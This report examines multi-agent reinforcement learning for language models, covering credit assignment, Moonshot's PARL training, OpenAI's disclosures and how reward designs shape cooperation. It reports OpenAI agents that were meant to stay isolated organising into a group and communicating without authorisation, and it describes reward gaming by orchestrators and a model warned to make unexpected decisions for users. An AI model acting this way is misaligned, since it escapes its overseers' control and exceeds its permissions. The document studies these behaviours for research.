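# Multi-agent training of language models and whether it carries over to how agents behave

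## How language models are trained to work in groups

Multi-agent training is reinforcement learning in which several language-model agents interact and the developer updates at least one of them based on the result. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, to pursue a task over many steps. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical reasons developers put agents into groups: each new agent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take in at once), a large task can be broken into smaller ones, and independent parts can run at the same time. Most such systems wrap software around a finished model that was not trained to work in a group, but a growing number of developers now train models to do so.

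In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation organised themselves into a large group. OpenAI attributed their unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training, and it became a pressing question whether such training also changes how agents behave elsewhere.

### Reinforcement learning on a single agent

A single agent with a search tool can answer a small research question, such as which of three bridges opened first, by looking up the three dates. To train it, the developer runs the model on the question several times and scores each attempt against the known answer. The developer then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that attempts above the average score become more probable and attempts below it less probable.

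*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form of this method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If one attempt in four names the right bridge, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also limits how much the model changes by clipping the effect of any one update and penalising the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself.

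The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so an agent that reads two unreliable pages and then guesses correctly is reinforced as strongly as one that checks every date. This matters more for agents than for chatbots. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), conventional reinforcement learning treats a language model's whole response as a single step, whereas an agent takes many steps and sees only part of its surroundings at each. Working out which steps contributed to the score is the problem of credit assignment.

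### Several agents and one score

The bridge question could also go to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator starts three subagents and assigns each of them one bridge. The developer then has to decide whose weights to update and whose result determines each agent's score, which are choices that don't come up with a single agent.

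Suppose three bridges opened in 1931, 1938 and 1957, and the subagent on the third bridge wrongly reports 1951. The orchestrator still names the first bridge as the oldest, and the team gets full marks. If every agent shares that score, training reinforces the wrong report. If the subagent on the first bridge reports 1941, the orchestrator names the second bridge and the team fails, so training discourages the other two subagents' accurate reports. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, identify reinforcing wrong reports and discouraging accurate ones as the central weakness of giving every agent the team's score.

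Assigning credit for the decision to delegate is even harder. If the orchestrator starts a subagent and the team succeeds, there is no record of the same run without that subagent. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that ordinary training runs cannot isolate the effect of such a decision unless the developer also samples the alternative or makes further assumptions. Zhang also expects the training signal for each decision to weaken as runs get longer and a single final score covers more decisions. Zhang argues this second point informally and does not say how fast the signal would weaken, but it is consistent with the training instability that Zhang reports from earlier work.

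GRPO needs some changes to train groups of agents, because comparing attempts with an average makes sense only if they did roughly the same job. An orchestrator and a searcher may have quite different spreads of scores, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes how a shared baseline for all agents makes updates unstable. PettingLLMs' software documentation, *AT-GRPO Algorithm*, describes one remedy, which is to group attempts by role and compare searchers only with searchers.

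### Four training arrangements

The simplest way around the credit problem is to train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents frozen, with their weights fixed. In the bridge example, training then changes only the orchestrator's choices about whether to delegate, how to word the three assignments, and whether to believe a date. The orchestrator receives the subagents' reports as outside information, much like web pages. Zhang considers this approach the cheapest and the most common in practice, and Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the ambiguity of credit as one reason for choosing it.

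Developers can also freeze the orchestrator and train only the subagents. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search subagents trained this way, with a reward only when the orchestrator answers correctly from what they retrieved. These subagents are trained on a shared outcome reward, meaning that their score depends on the orchestrator's final result. More often, developers train the orchestrator at the same time. All three bridge searchers then score well when the orchestrator names the right bridge and poorly when it does not, regardless of what each of them found.

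An individual reward instead scores each searcher on its own date. Gandhi and colleagues compared the two rewards on synthetic crafting puzzles, in which an agent has to make intermediate items before it can make the target. Agents with their own scores solved 89% of the test puzzles, compared with 79% for agents that inherited the top agent's score. However, every subtask in these puzzles can be checked exactly, which is rarely possible in open-ended research. For their research tasks, Gandhi and colleagues had another language model judge the subagents' work.

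Wu and colleagues tried something in between. They kept the team's score but had a judge model, with the correct answer and the subagent's search evidence in front of it, label each report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report never takes a penalty for the team's failure, a harmful one never takes credit for its success, and a neutral one gets the team's score as before. The mistaken 1951 report, if the judge labelled it harmful, would earn nothing from the team's right answer. They tested four versions of one model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web:

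| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared outcome reward | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Both roles, credit filtered by report quality | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

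The methods' accuracy figures are within about three points of each other, which is weak evidence for ranking them. The results on report quality are more informative. Under the shared outcome reward, the proportion of helpful reports fell by about six points from the starting model, and harmful reports became slightly more common. The filtered version had the highest proportion of helpful reports and the lowest proportion of harmful ones, but its training used the same rubric that measured the reports, so some improvement was to be expected. The decline under the shared reward doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a group can learn to finish its work in fewer steps while its members report less reliably.

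In a team trained on a group reward, by contrast, each agent submits its own answer instead of contributing to a single final one. The agents are peers, meaning that none has assigned authority over another. Three peers might each be asked for the date of one bridge, and each would receive the average of the three results as its score. A peer that has already found its date can raise its own score by helping a slower one, provided that the two can exchange messages. It can also do very little and still benefit from the others' results. Zhang lists such free-riding among the recurring failures of shared rewards.

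In self-play, a model plays with or against copies of itself. In a competitive version of the bridge task, one copy would submit a date, true or invented, and another would decide whether to accept it, so that one gains what the other loses. The opponent improves along with the model. A ModelScope developers' blog post describes a mixed case built on Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden team of werewolves tries to deceive the villagers and a player called the seer tries to identify the werewolves. One small model plays both the werewolves and the seer during training, while a larger, static model plays the remaining characters. This demonstration was not a controlled study, but it shows how the same weights can practise both deceiving others and detecting deception.

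Real systems combine these arrangements. For example, Gandhi and colleagues train a model to delegate to copies of itself, which is cooperative self-play in the broad sense, but they score each copy on its own task.

### One set of weights in every role

An orchestrator and its subagents are often the same model. Wu and colleagues use a single set of weights for the orchestrator, the subagents and the two verifiers that check reports and final answers; only the instructions and the context differ. Gandhi and colleagues likewise use one model at every level of delegation. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), by contrast, describes a main agent and a search agent that are separate models on separate servers. They are updated separately, and a database of rewards links them during training.

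When the searcher and orchestrator share weights, an update from a searcher's attempt also changes the orchestrator, which doesn't happen when they are separate models. The shared model can still behave differently in each role because the prompt specifies its role, but the method doesn't guarantee that a habit rewarded in one role will stay confined to it. For example, a model that learns as a searcher to take its assignment at face value might also take a subagent's report at face value as the orchestrator, though this would need to be tested.

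Freezing the subagents does not fully remove the issue, because a developer may freeze them during training and then put the updated weights into every role. The deployed subagents then differ from the ones the orchestrator trained with. Wu and colleagues warn of this mismatch, but their results do not show that it does harm. The version with frozen subagents was about two points less accurate than the starting model, yet its subagents' reports were no worse.

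### How far a trained behaviour can carry

Transfer occurs when a model shows a trained behaviour in a setting different from the one where that behaviour was rewarded. Transfer would be more surprising the more the two settings differ, and four degrees of difference are worth distinguishing.

The shortest distance over which training can carry over is to new tasks in the same harness. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, its standing instructions and the program that carries out its actions. Zhang treats it as a fixed interface during training, since it determines both what the model sees and what it can do. For example, an orchestrator trained on questions about bridges might get a question about tunnels, with the same command for starting subagents. Gandhi and colleagues provide good evidence for this kind of transfer. They trained only on crafting puzzles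 of medium difficulty and then tested on hard ones, where their delegating agents solved 88% and a single agent trained on the same puzzles solved 20%. Part of that gap must come from having subagents available, since the single agent had none. The delegating agents also learned to build deeper chains of delegation than training had allowed.

The next change is in the orchestrator's partners. It now works with subagents from another developer, or with thirty subagents instead of three. Habits that worked with copies of itself may fail with other models. For instance, it may have learned to leave details out of an assignment because its copies would fill them in. Zhang notes that there has been little research even on changing the team size, which developers do routinely.

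Moving to a new role is a larger change, as when a model trained as an orchestrator serves as a subagent, or one trained as a subagent works beside peers. When the roles share weights, training in one can affect behavior in another without anyone intending it.

The settings furthest from training are those that make no provision for cooperation. The agent works on the bridge question alone, with no command for starting subagents, no message channel and no mention of other agents. To cooperate, it would have to discover that others exist and find a way to reach them with tools meant for something else. Success on harder puzzles in a harness with a built-in delegation command gives very little evidence about this case. Gandhi and colleagues trained separately for each domain and left even the transfer of delegation between domains to future work.

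Transfer varies in kind as well as distance. Training can improve an agent's skill, so that it does something better when the task calls for it, or change its disposition, so that it does the thing unasked. An orchestrator that writes clearer assignments for its three searchers has gained skill. An agent that looks for others to share a search with, despite being told to work alone, has shown a disposition, though it may do so clumsily. The success rates on hard puzzles mainly measure skill.

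Training can instil a tendency to delegate within the training setting. In one experiment, Gandhi and colleagues added a bonus to the reward for each subtask that a subagent completed. The agents began launching many subagents on easy and unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate collapsed after about forty training steps. Basing the bonus on the proportion of subtasks completed, rather than the number, avoided this.

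Skill at delegating is easily confused with a disposition to delegate. An agent that has become good at delegating benefits more from it and may delegate more often for that reason alone, so a higher rate of delegation is weak evidence of a disposition. Better evidence would come from comparing models that had the multi-agent training with otherwise similar models that did not, on tasks where delegation brings no benefit or that the agent is told to do alone.

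## What developers have disclosed about multi-agent training

Several developers sell products in which one model directs others, but these products are weak evidence about training, because they may run on models that were never trained to work in a group. In a May 2026 survey, Zhang therefore relied on company technical reports only where they gave details of training or evaluation. Zhang treated product documentation and blog posts as evidence only of how a system runs, unless they explicitly described a training mechanism.

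On that basis, Zhang compared Kimi Agent Swarm, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Kimi was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic had described many agents working in parallel but had not disclosed whether they used reinforcement learning to train coordination itself, though OpenAI has since said more.

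### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on 27 January 2026. Its Agent Swarm mode lets the model decide when to split a task, how many subagents to start and what each should specialise in. Moonshot traces the idea to June 2025, when an employee automating her daily stock research realised, at her hundredth line of if-else rules, that she was writing a multi-agent system by hand.

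The training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator, which gets tools for creating subagents and assigning work to them. The subagents run on frozen checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through its training.

Kimi Team, the Moonshot AI group that wrote the technical report, froze the subagents both to avoid the credit problem and to keep training stable. If the subagents were also learning, the same assignment could produce a different kind of report at each stage of training, and the orchestrator would have to keep adjusting. Moonshot AI compares this to a football team whose players all change tactics at once.

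Freezing the subagents also let Kimi Team save computation by training the orchestrator with small subagents before moving to larger ones. The orchestrator's subagents therefore changed at least once during training, but Kimi Team does not report how well its learned behavior carried over to the new ones.

K2.5's subagents during training came from intermediate checkpoints, while Kimi Team describes those in its tests after training as "K2.5-based". Kimi Team does not compare how the two behave, so its results cannot show whether orchestration training changed how the model acts as a subagent.

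The update rule resembles GRPO, except that it does not divide by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts at the bridge question succeeds, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The rule also ignores any token (a word or piece of a word) whose probability has moved too far since the model generated the response. Kimi Team found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

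### The reward and the problem of serial collapse

The PARL reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The performance term, r_perf, scores the success and quality of the final answer. The parallel term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. The finish term, r_finish, rewards it according to the proportion of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the parallel and finish terms, and Kimi Team reduces both to zero over the course of training.

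The parallel term is meant to prevent what Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. A likely cause is the comparison with the average. An orchestrator that has never delegated will probably write poor assignments at first, so its attempts with subagents will tend to score below those in which it works alone, and training will then make delegation rarer. Once the orchestrator no longer starts subagents, it can't learn to use them well. A bonus for starting them keeps the orchestrator delegating until it improves.

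The orchestrator can game that bonus by starting many subagents without dividing the work in any meaningful way, which Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The finish term is meant to discourage this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Gandhi and colleagues had a similar problem with their bonus for completed subtasks, and they also solved it by rewarding the proportion completed instead of the number.

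Kimi Team states the formula without giving values for the two weights or an exact definition of r_parallel, but invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that both weights start at 0.2, that r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator starts several subagents, and that a right answer is worth 1. Four attempts at the bridge question would then score as follows:

| Attempt | Reward early in training | Reward once both weights are zero |
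|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone, right answer | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three subagents, all finish, right answer | 1.40 | 1 |
| Three subagents, all finish, wrong answer | 0.40 | 0 |
| Twelve subagents, three finish, wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 |

Early in training, the average is about 0.76, so the successful team gets an advantage of about +0.64 and the successful lone worker only +0.24. Once the weights reach zero, both get +0.5, and delegating no longer earns extra reward in itself.

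In the same example, three subagents with trivial assignments would finish them all and earn the full 0.4, even if the orchestrator did the real work. This is because the finish term checks whether subtasks are feasible, not whether they are useful. Reducing both weights to zero removes the incentive to delegate pointless subtasks.

Moonshot AI says the parallel and finish reward terms carry weight early in training "to force the habit of parallel collaboration". So the developer set out to instil a tendency to delegate as well as the skill. Whether the tendency continues after the bonus ends depends on what the rest of the training rewards.

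The training tasks still favour delegation after the bonus has gone. Kimi Team wrote synthetic prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within fixed limits on reasoning steps and tool calls. Some require a wide search across many independent sources, and others require several lines of reasoning that are combined late in the task. Others are modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, so it learns to delegate without being asked, although the harness always provides a command for doing so.

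### How Kimi counts time

A team of agents can finish sooner than a single agent while doing more work in total. Kimi Team measures the time with "critical steps", a count that follows only the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three bridge searchers, which need 4, 6 and 9 steps, and then one step to answer. The agents take 21 steps in total, but only 11 critical steps (1 + 9 + 1). If the orchestrator splits the longest search into parts of 5 and 4 steps, the total stays at 21 and the critical steps fall to 8 (1 + 6 + 1).

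Kimi Team limits critical steps, not total steps, in both training and evaluation. A task that would take a single agent past the limit can fit within it if the orchestrator divides the work evenly. This encourages the orchestrator to divide tasks well, and Kimi Team notes that extra subtasks bring little benefit unless they shorten the slowest branch.

Extra subagents also add very little to the critical-step count. In the example, the orchestrator could add thirty more searchers, each taking up to 6 steps, and the critical steps would still be 8. Kimi Team generally uses a separate reward for using fewer tokens in its reinforcement learning, but it does not explain whether or how that reward applies to the subagents' tokens in PARL. Moonshot AI warns customers that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

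### What the reported gains show

Kimi Team compared Agent Swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent on BrowseComp, on WideSearch (a benchmark of broad information gathering) and on an in-house benchmark designed for parallel work:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, item-level F1 | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

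Item-level F1 combines how many of the wanted items the system found with how many of its answers were right. Much of what looks like the largest gain, 17.8 points on BrowseComp, seems to come from having more room in the context window. When Kimi Team gave the single agent a simple way to discard its accumulated history, it reached 74.9%, narrowing the gap to 3.5 points. Agent Swarm also addresses limited context space, by giving each subagent its own working memory and returning only the relevant results to the orchestrator.

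Kimi Team measured the speed-up on WideSearch by comparing how long each system took to reach a given score, from 30% to 70%. The swarm was 3 times faster at 30% and 4.5 times faster at 70%. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to over 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. This is good evidence that parallel work saves time on this kind of task, and that the saving grows as the target score rises.

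These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training, since only the swarm has subagents. Isolating it would require a third system with the same tools and subagents but an orchestrator not trained with PARL. Wu and colleagues made roughly that comparison in their own system and found that training only the orchestrator did not improve accuracy. Their result doesn't contradict Kimi's, since the model and the training were different, but it shows why the comparison is needed.

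Kimi Team reports that K2.5's accuracy and degree of parallelism both rose gradually during training. This is more direct evidence that training changed how often K2.5 works in parallel, but it is weak evidence of a lasting disposition, because a bonus for starting subagents would be enough to increase parallelism.

Kimi Team tested how far some kinds of training other than orchestration training carry over. Reinforcement learning on images raised scores on three text-only benchmarks by about two points each. On the earlier K2 Thinking model, training that rewarded shorter reasoning on mathematics and programming also shortened the model's answers to general science and knowledge questions. The shorter reasoning is the closer parallel to delegation, because it is a habit as well as a skill, and it appeared on tasks where the developer had not rewarded it. Kimi Team reports the results of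 its orchestration training only for the swarm, and these results don't show whether a trained habit of delegating spreads in the same way.

### Later Kimi models

Kimi Team reports that the first version of Agent Swarm could direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and raised the limits to 300 subagents and about 4,000 steps, of which the orchestrator takes 15. At both maximums, each subagent would take an average of about 15 steps in the older version and 13 in the newer one. The increase in total steps therefore comes from adding agents, each of which still does a fairly short job.

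Zhang treats these limits as Moonshot's own description of its product, which nobody has independently reproduced. The limits apply to what the system can run for a customer, which is up to 300 subagents. It may have trained with far fewer, and the published account of K2.6 does not give the size of its training teams.

Moonshot AI explains how K2.6 learned to coordinate in the same way as for K2.5, with frozen subagents and the three-part reward, and repeats its claim of a 4.5-fold speed-up. But it reports that Agent Swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3%, while the K2.5 technical report gives 60.6% and 78.4%. The gains are almost the same, at 17.4 and 17.8 points. Moonshot AI does not say which model or test settings produced the lower scores, so they cannot be used to measure progress between the two versions.

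K2.6 also came with a research preview called Claw Groups, which Zhang describes as coordinating agents from different vendors. An orchestrator would then work with a much wider range of agents than in PARL, where its partners all came from Moonshot's own models. But Claw Groups is a product feature, and supporting it does not require training with other vendors' agents.

Moonshot AI announced a larger model, K3, in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events in which the model used more than 20 subagents at once. The announcement leaves details of training to a separate technical report, and the example cannot show whether K3 was trained with PARL or another method.

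Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. The company attributes this to its particular emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training, and it advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. Moonshot offers no experiment to support this explanation, and the warning does not concern cooperation between agents. Still, Moonshot acknowledges that a habit useful on hard training tasks can appear where users don't want it.

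### OpenAI's statements of August 2026

OpenAI gave its fullest account of its multi-agent training in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which explains the July incident. OpenAI writes that agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. For "some fraction of samples", it enables features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. OpenAI does not give the fraction or distinguish training from evaluation in that sentence.

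OpenAI says that it both trains and deploys multi-agent systems whose members can communicate about a shared task through a collaboration tool. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI adds that its frontier models learn to communicate with one another when they have this tool. A model can choose to start a small number of subagents and divide the work among them, and the agents can then exchange information. OpenAI says the purpose is to let its models work quickly and in a distributed way.

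In Moonshot's PARL, subagents work separately and report to the orchestrator, and Kimi Team describes no channel between them. OpenAI's agents can exchange information within the group. This difference matters for transfer because OpenAI's training gives at least some practice in communicating with other agents as well as in handing out work. OpenAI also describes a small number of subagents, whereas Moonshot advertises hundreds.

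OpenAI has not said which agents' weights it updates. Training models "to communicate with one another" suggests that the agents on both sides of an exchange might learn from it, but OpenAI could also update only the orchestrator, the agent that starts the others. Either way, training would directly shape how the orchestrator writes and responds to messages, but it would directly shape how the subagents do so only if their weights are updated too.

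The reward is equally unclear. OpenAI describes its multi-agent training as a setting in which collaborating with other agents is beneficial, which implies that cooperation tends to raise an agent's score. This could be true of an individual reward, a group reward or a shared outcome reward, but each encourages different behaviour towards peers.

OpenAI also doesn't make clear which models the statement covers. It refers to its frontier models as a group and doesn't separately describe how it trained GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, or Astra, which it was then preparing for release. The account shows that multi-agent training is part of how OpenAI makes its leading models, but readers can't use it to compare models that had more of that training with models that had less.

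OpenAI has announced further training in response to the incident. It is building reinforcement learning environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to keep to their original task and permissions even with persuasive peers. It is also expanding the use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI says many of its advances in alignment are already going into its next generation of models, but it gave no results for these new environments. It also did not explain whether the environments put several live agents together or show a single agent prepared messages. Only the first would be multi-agent training, although both could change how a model treats its peers.

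### Anthropic and the limits of public evidence

The public material on Anthropic that Zhang examined describes how the company's software divides work and starts agents, but not whether Anthropic rewarded its models for coordinating during training. Claude Code comes with built-in subagents and lets users define their own. Anthropic has also published an account of sixteen copies of Claude working in parallel to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

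The compiler project shows that Claude can contribute to a large shared project when the surrounding software supports it. This is equally consistent with dedicated multi-agent training and with a model that is simply good at programming and follows clear instructions. The same is true of Codex, which OpenAI presents as a command centre for managing software agents in parallel. OpenAI's August statement makes it more likely that the models behind Codex had multi-agent training, but it concerns frontier models in general and does not mention Codex when discussing such training.

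Zhang's survey ended on 4 May 2026, so its finding about OpenAI predates the August disclosures. Zhang, an independent researcher working alone, kept 84 of 116 candidate works and sorted them by hand, without measuring whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Zhang describes the collection as curated, not exhaustive. The survey compares only three commercial systems, Kimi, Codex and Claude Code, so it cannot show whether Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, MiniMax or Sakana AI train models to work in groups.

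Zhang's survey divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang found no explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when to stop anywhere in the collection, even in detailed disclosures such as Kimi's. PARL directly rewards starting subagents and finishing subtasks. It rewards combining the reports well and recognising when the team has done enough only indirectly, through the final answer and the limit on steps.

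| Developer and system | Disclosed training | Who is updated | Reward | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 | PARL, with prompts that favour parallel work | Orchestrator only; subagents frozen | Final result, plus temporary bonuses for starting subagents and finishing subtasks | Values of the bonus weights; effect of the training apart from having subagents |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | PARL, described as for K2.5 | Orchestrator only; subagents frozen | Same three terms | Size of the teams used in training; source of the lower BrowseComp figures |
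| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | None in the launch announcement | Not stated there | Not stated there | Whether the use of subagents was a training target |
| OpenAI, frontier models | Training to delegate and communicate through a collaboration tool, for a fraction of samples | Not stated | Collaboration is "beneficial"; no formula | The fraction, the roles updated, the form of the reward and the models covered |
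| OpenAI, Codex (to May 2026) | None specific to coordination | Not stated | Not stated | Whether coordination was a training target |
| Anthropic, Claude Code (to May 2026) | None specific to coordination | Not stated | Not stated | Whether coordination was a training target |

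## Which behaviours each training design rewards

OpenAI has not published the reward it uses in multi-agent training, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the agents' behaviour in the July incident. Outsiders can still predict what each kind of reward would encourage and compare those predictions with what the agents did.

A reward reinforces a behaviour only if three conditions hold. The model must show the behaviour at least occasionally during training, because reinforcement learning changes the probability of things the model already tries. The behaviour must also change the score, and the training method must compare scores in a way that detects this difference, because GRPO and related methods respond only to scores above or below an average. If any of these conditions fails, training leaves the behaviour as common or rare as it was before.

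### Helping a peer at one's own cost

Suppose five agents each have their own task and a 0.3 chance of solving it. One can abandon its task to help the other four, which raises each of their chances to 0.5.

Under an individual reward, the helper's expected score falls from 0.3 to 0, so training discourages the sacrifice. Under a group reward that sums all five results, the expected total rises from 1.5 (5 × 0.3) to 2.0 (4 × 0.5), so training reinforces it. Some commentators later used this reasoning to explain the July incident.

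A developer can also mix the two rewards, using a weight t between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − t) × own score + t × team mean

If the helper keeps working on its own task, it expects 0.3 whatever the weight. If it helps, its own score is 0 and the team mean is 0.4 (2.0 ÷ 5), so it expects 0.4t. Helping pays only when t exceeds 0.75:

| Reward | Expected reward for working on its own task | Expected reward for helping | Effect of training |
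|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.30 | 0 | Discourages helping |
| Mixed, t = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Discourages helping |
| Mixed, t = 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neutral |
| Mixed, t = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Reinforces helping |
| Summed group | 1.50 | 2.00 | Reinforces helping |

The threshold depends heavily on how much the helper gives up. If helping lowers its own chance only from 0.3 to 0.25, with the same benefit to the others, then any t above 0.25 is enough. An agent that has already submitted a correct answer loses nothing by helping, so any positive t is enough. Complete sacrifice is therefore much stronger evidence of a heavily weighted group reward than help for which the agent gives up little.

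Even a pure group reward favours a division of labour, in which a few agents help and the rest finish their tasks, over sacrifice by everyone. Once one agent has given up its task, the other four expect 0.5 each, or 2.0 in total. If a second agent also gave up its task, it would have to raise the remaining three to more than 0.67 each to make up for its own lost chance.

An individual reward discourages sacrifice even when all five agents are copies of one model and the other four together gain more than the helper loses. This is because training assigns credit to actions. When the helper scores zero, training makes helping less probable. When the other four succeed, training makes their own searching and answering more probable, and it also reinforces accepting help. All of these updates go into the same weights, but only the helper's update concerns the decision to help.

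An individual reward can reinforce trade, because an agent raises its own score when it spends a little effort on a peer and gets something more valuable back before the run ends. It cannot reinforce giving up one's entire chance of success in this way, because the peer then cannot repay the helper within the same run.

The mixed reward has a precedent in OpenAI Five, a system of five agents that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, entirely by self-play from random parameters. Matches are long, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a reward more detailed than winning made it easier to assign credit. Each agent controlled one character and earned points for gains such as gold and experience. A weight called "team spirit" blended those points with the team's average, as t does above.

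In one experiment, OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.2 at the start of training to 0.97 at the end. The low initial value let each agent learn the effects of its own actions before its reward came to depend mostly on its teammates. In the five-agent example, training would discourage complete sacrifice at 0.2 and reinforce it at 0.97. OpenAI Five was not a language model, so although the experiment shows that OpenAI has used such a reward, it is not direct evidence of how OpenAI trains its current models.

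### Why the comparison must be between teams

The model learns nothing from a group reward if the developer compares agents only with their own teammates. Suppose the helper's team solves two tasks. Under the summed reward, all five agents receive 2, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero, however useful the helper's sacrifice was.

The mixed reward discourages sacrifice for any t below 1, because it produces the same update as an individual reward. The team mean is the same for everyone in the team, so it cancels out when an agent is compared with its teammates. This leaves only the differences in their own scores, multiplied by (1 − t), and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor too. The helper scores zero, so it ranks below any teammate that succeeded.

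To reinforce sacrifice, the developer has to run several teams on the same tasks and compare their results. *DecArena* (2026) describes such a procedure for agents that collaborate without central control. It collects eight complete team runs per task, normalises their rewards against one another and gives every decision in a run the same advantage. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison between whole runs for an orchestrator and its subagents.

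Comparing teams gives a noisy signal. In the example, if each agent succeeds or fails independently, a team with one helper outscores an otherwise identical team without one about 51% of the time, ties about 25% of the time, and does worse about 24% of the time. Training therefore takes many comparisons to distinguish the benefit of helping from luck.

Knowing that a developer used a group reward is therefore not enough to tell what the model learned. That also depends on how heavily the group reward was weighted, how much an agent gave up by helping in the training tasks, and how runs were compared, and OpenAI has disclosed none of these.

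### Seeking contact and adopting a peer's goal

Under almost any cooperative or individual reward, an agent with a difficult task can gain from finding other agents. If a peer's notes would raise the agent's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4, finding that peer adds 0.1 to the agent's expected score, minus whatever score it loses by searching. An individual reward can therefore reinforce seeking contact, provided agents sometimes find useful peers during training.

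The rewards differ more in what they encourage once agents are in contact. An individual reward favours taking information, and giving it when the agent expects something in return. A group reward also favours giving information without expecting anything back. The contrast is clearest for an agent that has already solved its task. In the five-agent example, such an agent can still add 0.8 to the expected team total by raising the other four from 0.3 to 0.5 each. Under an individual reward it has no reason to help them, and any penalty for extra steps gives it a reason to finish without helping.

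Most published training designs don't require agents to look for a way to communicate. The harness either provides a channel to other agents or provides none. In WideSeek-R1, for example, subagents work in separate contexts and cannot write to one another. This kind of training can teach an agent to use a channel, but it doesn't directly teach it to look for one. To teach that, some training runs would need a channel that the agent had to discover, whether the developer put it there deliberately or left it open by mistake.

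Rewarding the messages themselves could also make agents communicate more. Zhang lists "communication padding" as a recurring failure, in which agents learn to write longer messages to collect partial credit when a judge scores their messages. An agent trained this way might communicate a lot without helping anyone. Frequent messages are therefore poor evidence that an agent was trained with a group reward, unless they also improve the other agents' results.

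An agent that adopts a peer's goal keeps pursuing the aim behind the peer's request and chooses new steps towards it, rather than just helping with that one request. A group reward reinforces this when the agent can contribute more to the peer's task than to its own. For example, if an agent has a 0.05 chance of solving its own task but can raise a peer's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, switching adds 0.15 to the expected total reward. Under an individual reward, switching lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.05, so training discourages it.

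The reward in this example depends on the peer's result, but it does not necessarily teach the agent to check whether this is still true in other settings. In ordinary group training, every peer shares the reward, so an agent that helps only those who share its reward acts exactly like one that helps any agent that asks. Both receive the same scores, so the reward favours neither rule, although the two would lead to very different behaviour in an evaluation that scored each agent separately.

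A developer could distinguish between these rules by varying the reward and showing the agent how it varied. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, at one stage, OpenAI Five's developers set team spirit at random for each game and gave its value to the agent. In the five-agent example, an agent would then do best to abandon its own task when the weight was 0.97 and continue with it when the weight was 0.2, a contrast that training with a fixed weight does not provide.

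### Whom a subagent learns to obey

Unlike the five peers, a subagent under a shared outcome reward submits no separate answer, so it usually has no score of its own to give up. Its main task is to do useful work based on another agent's message.

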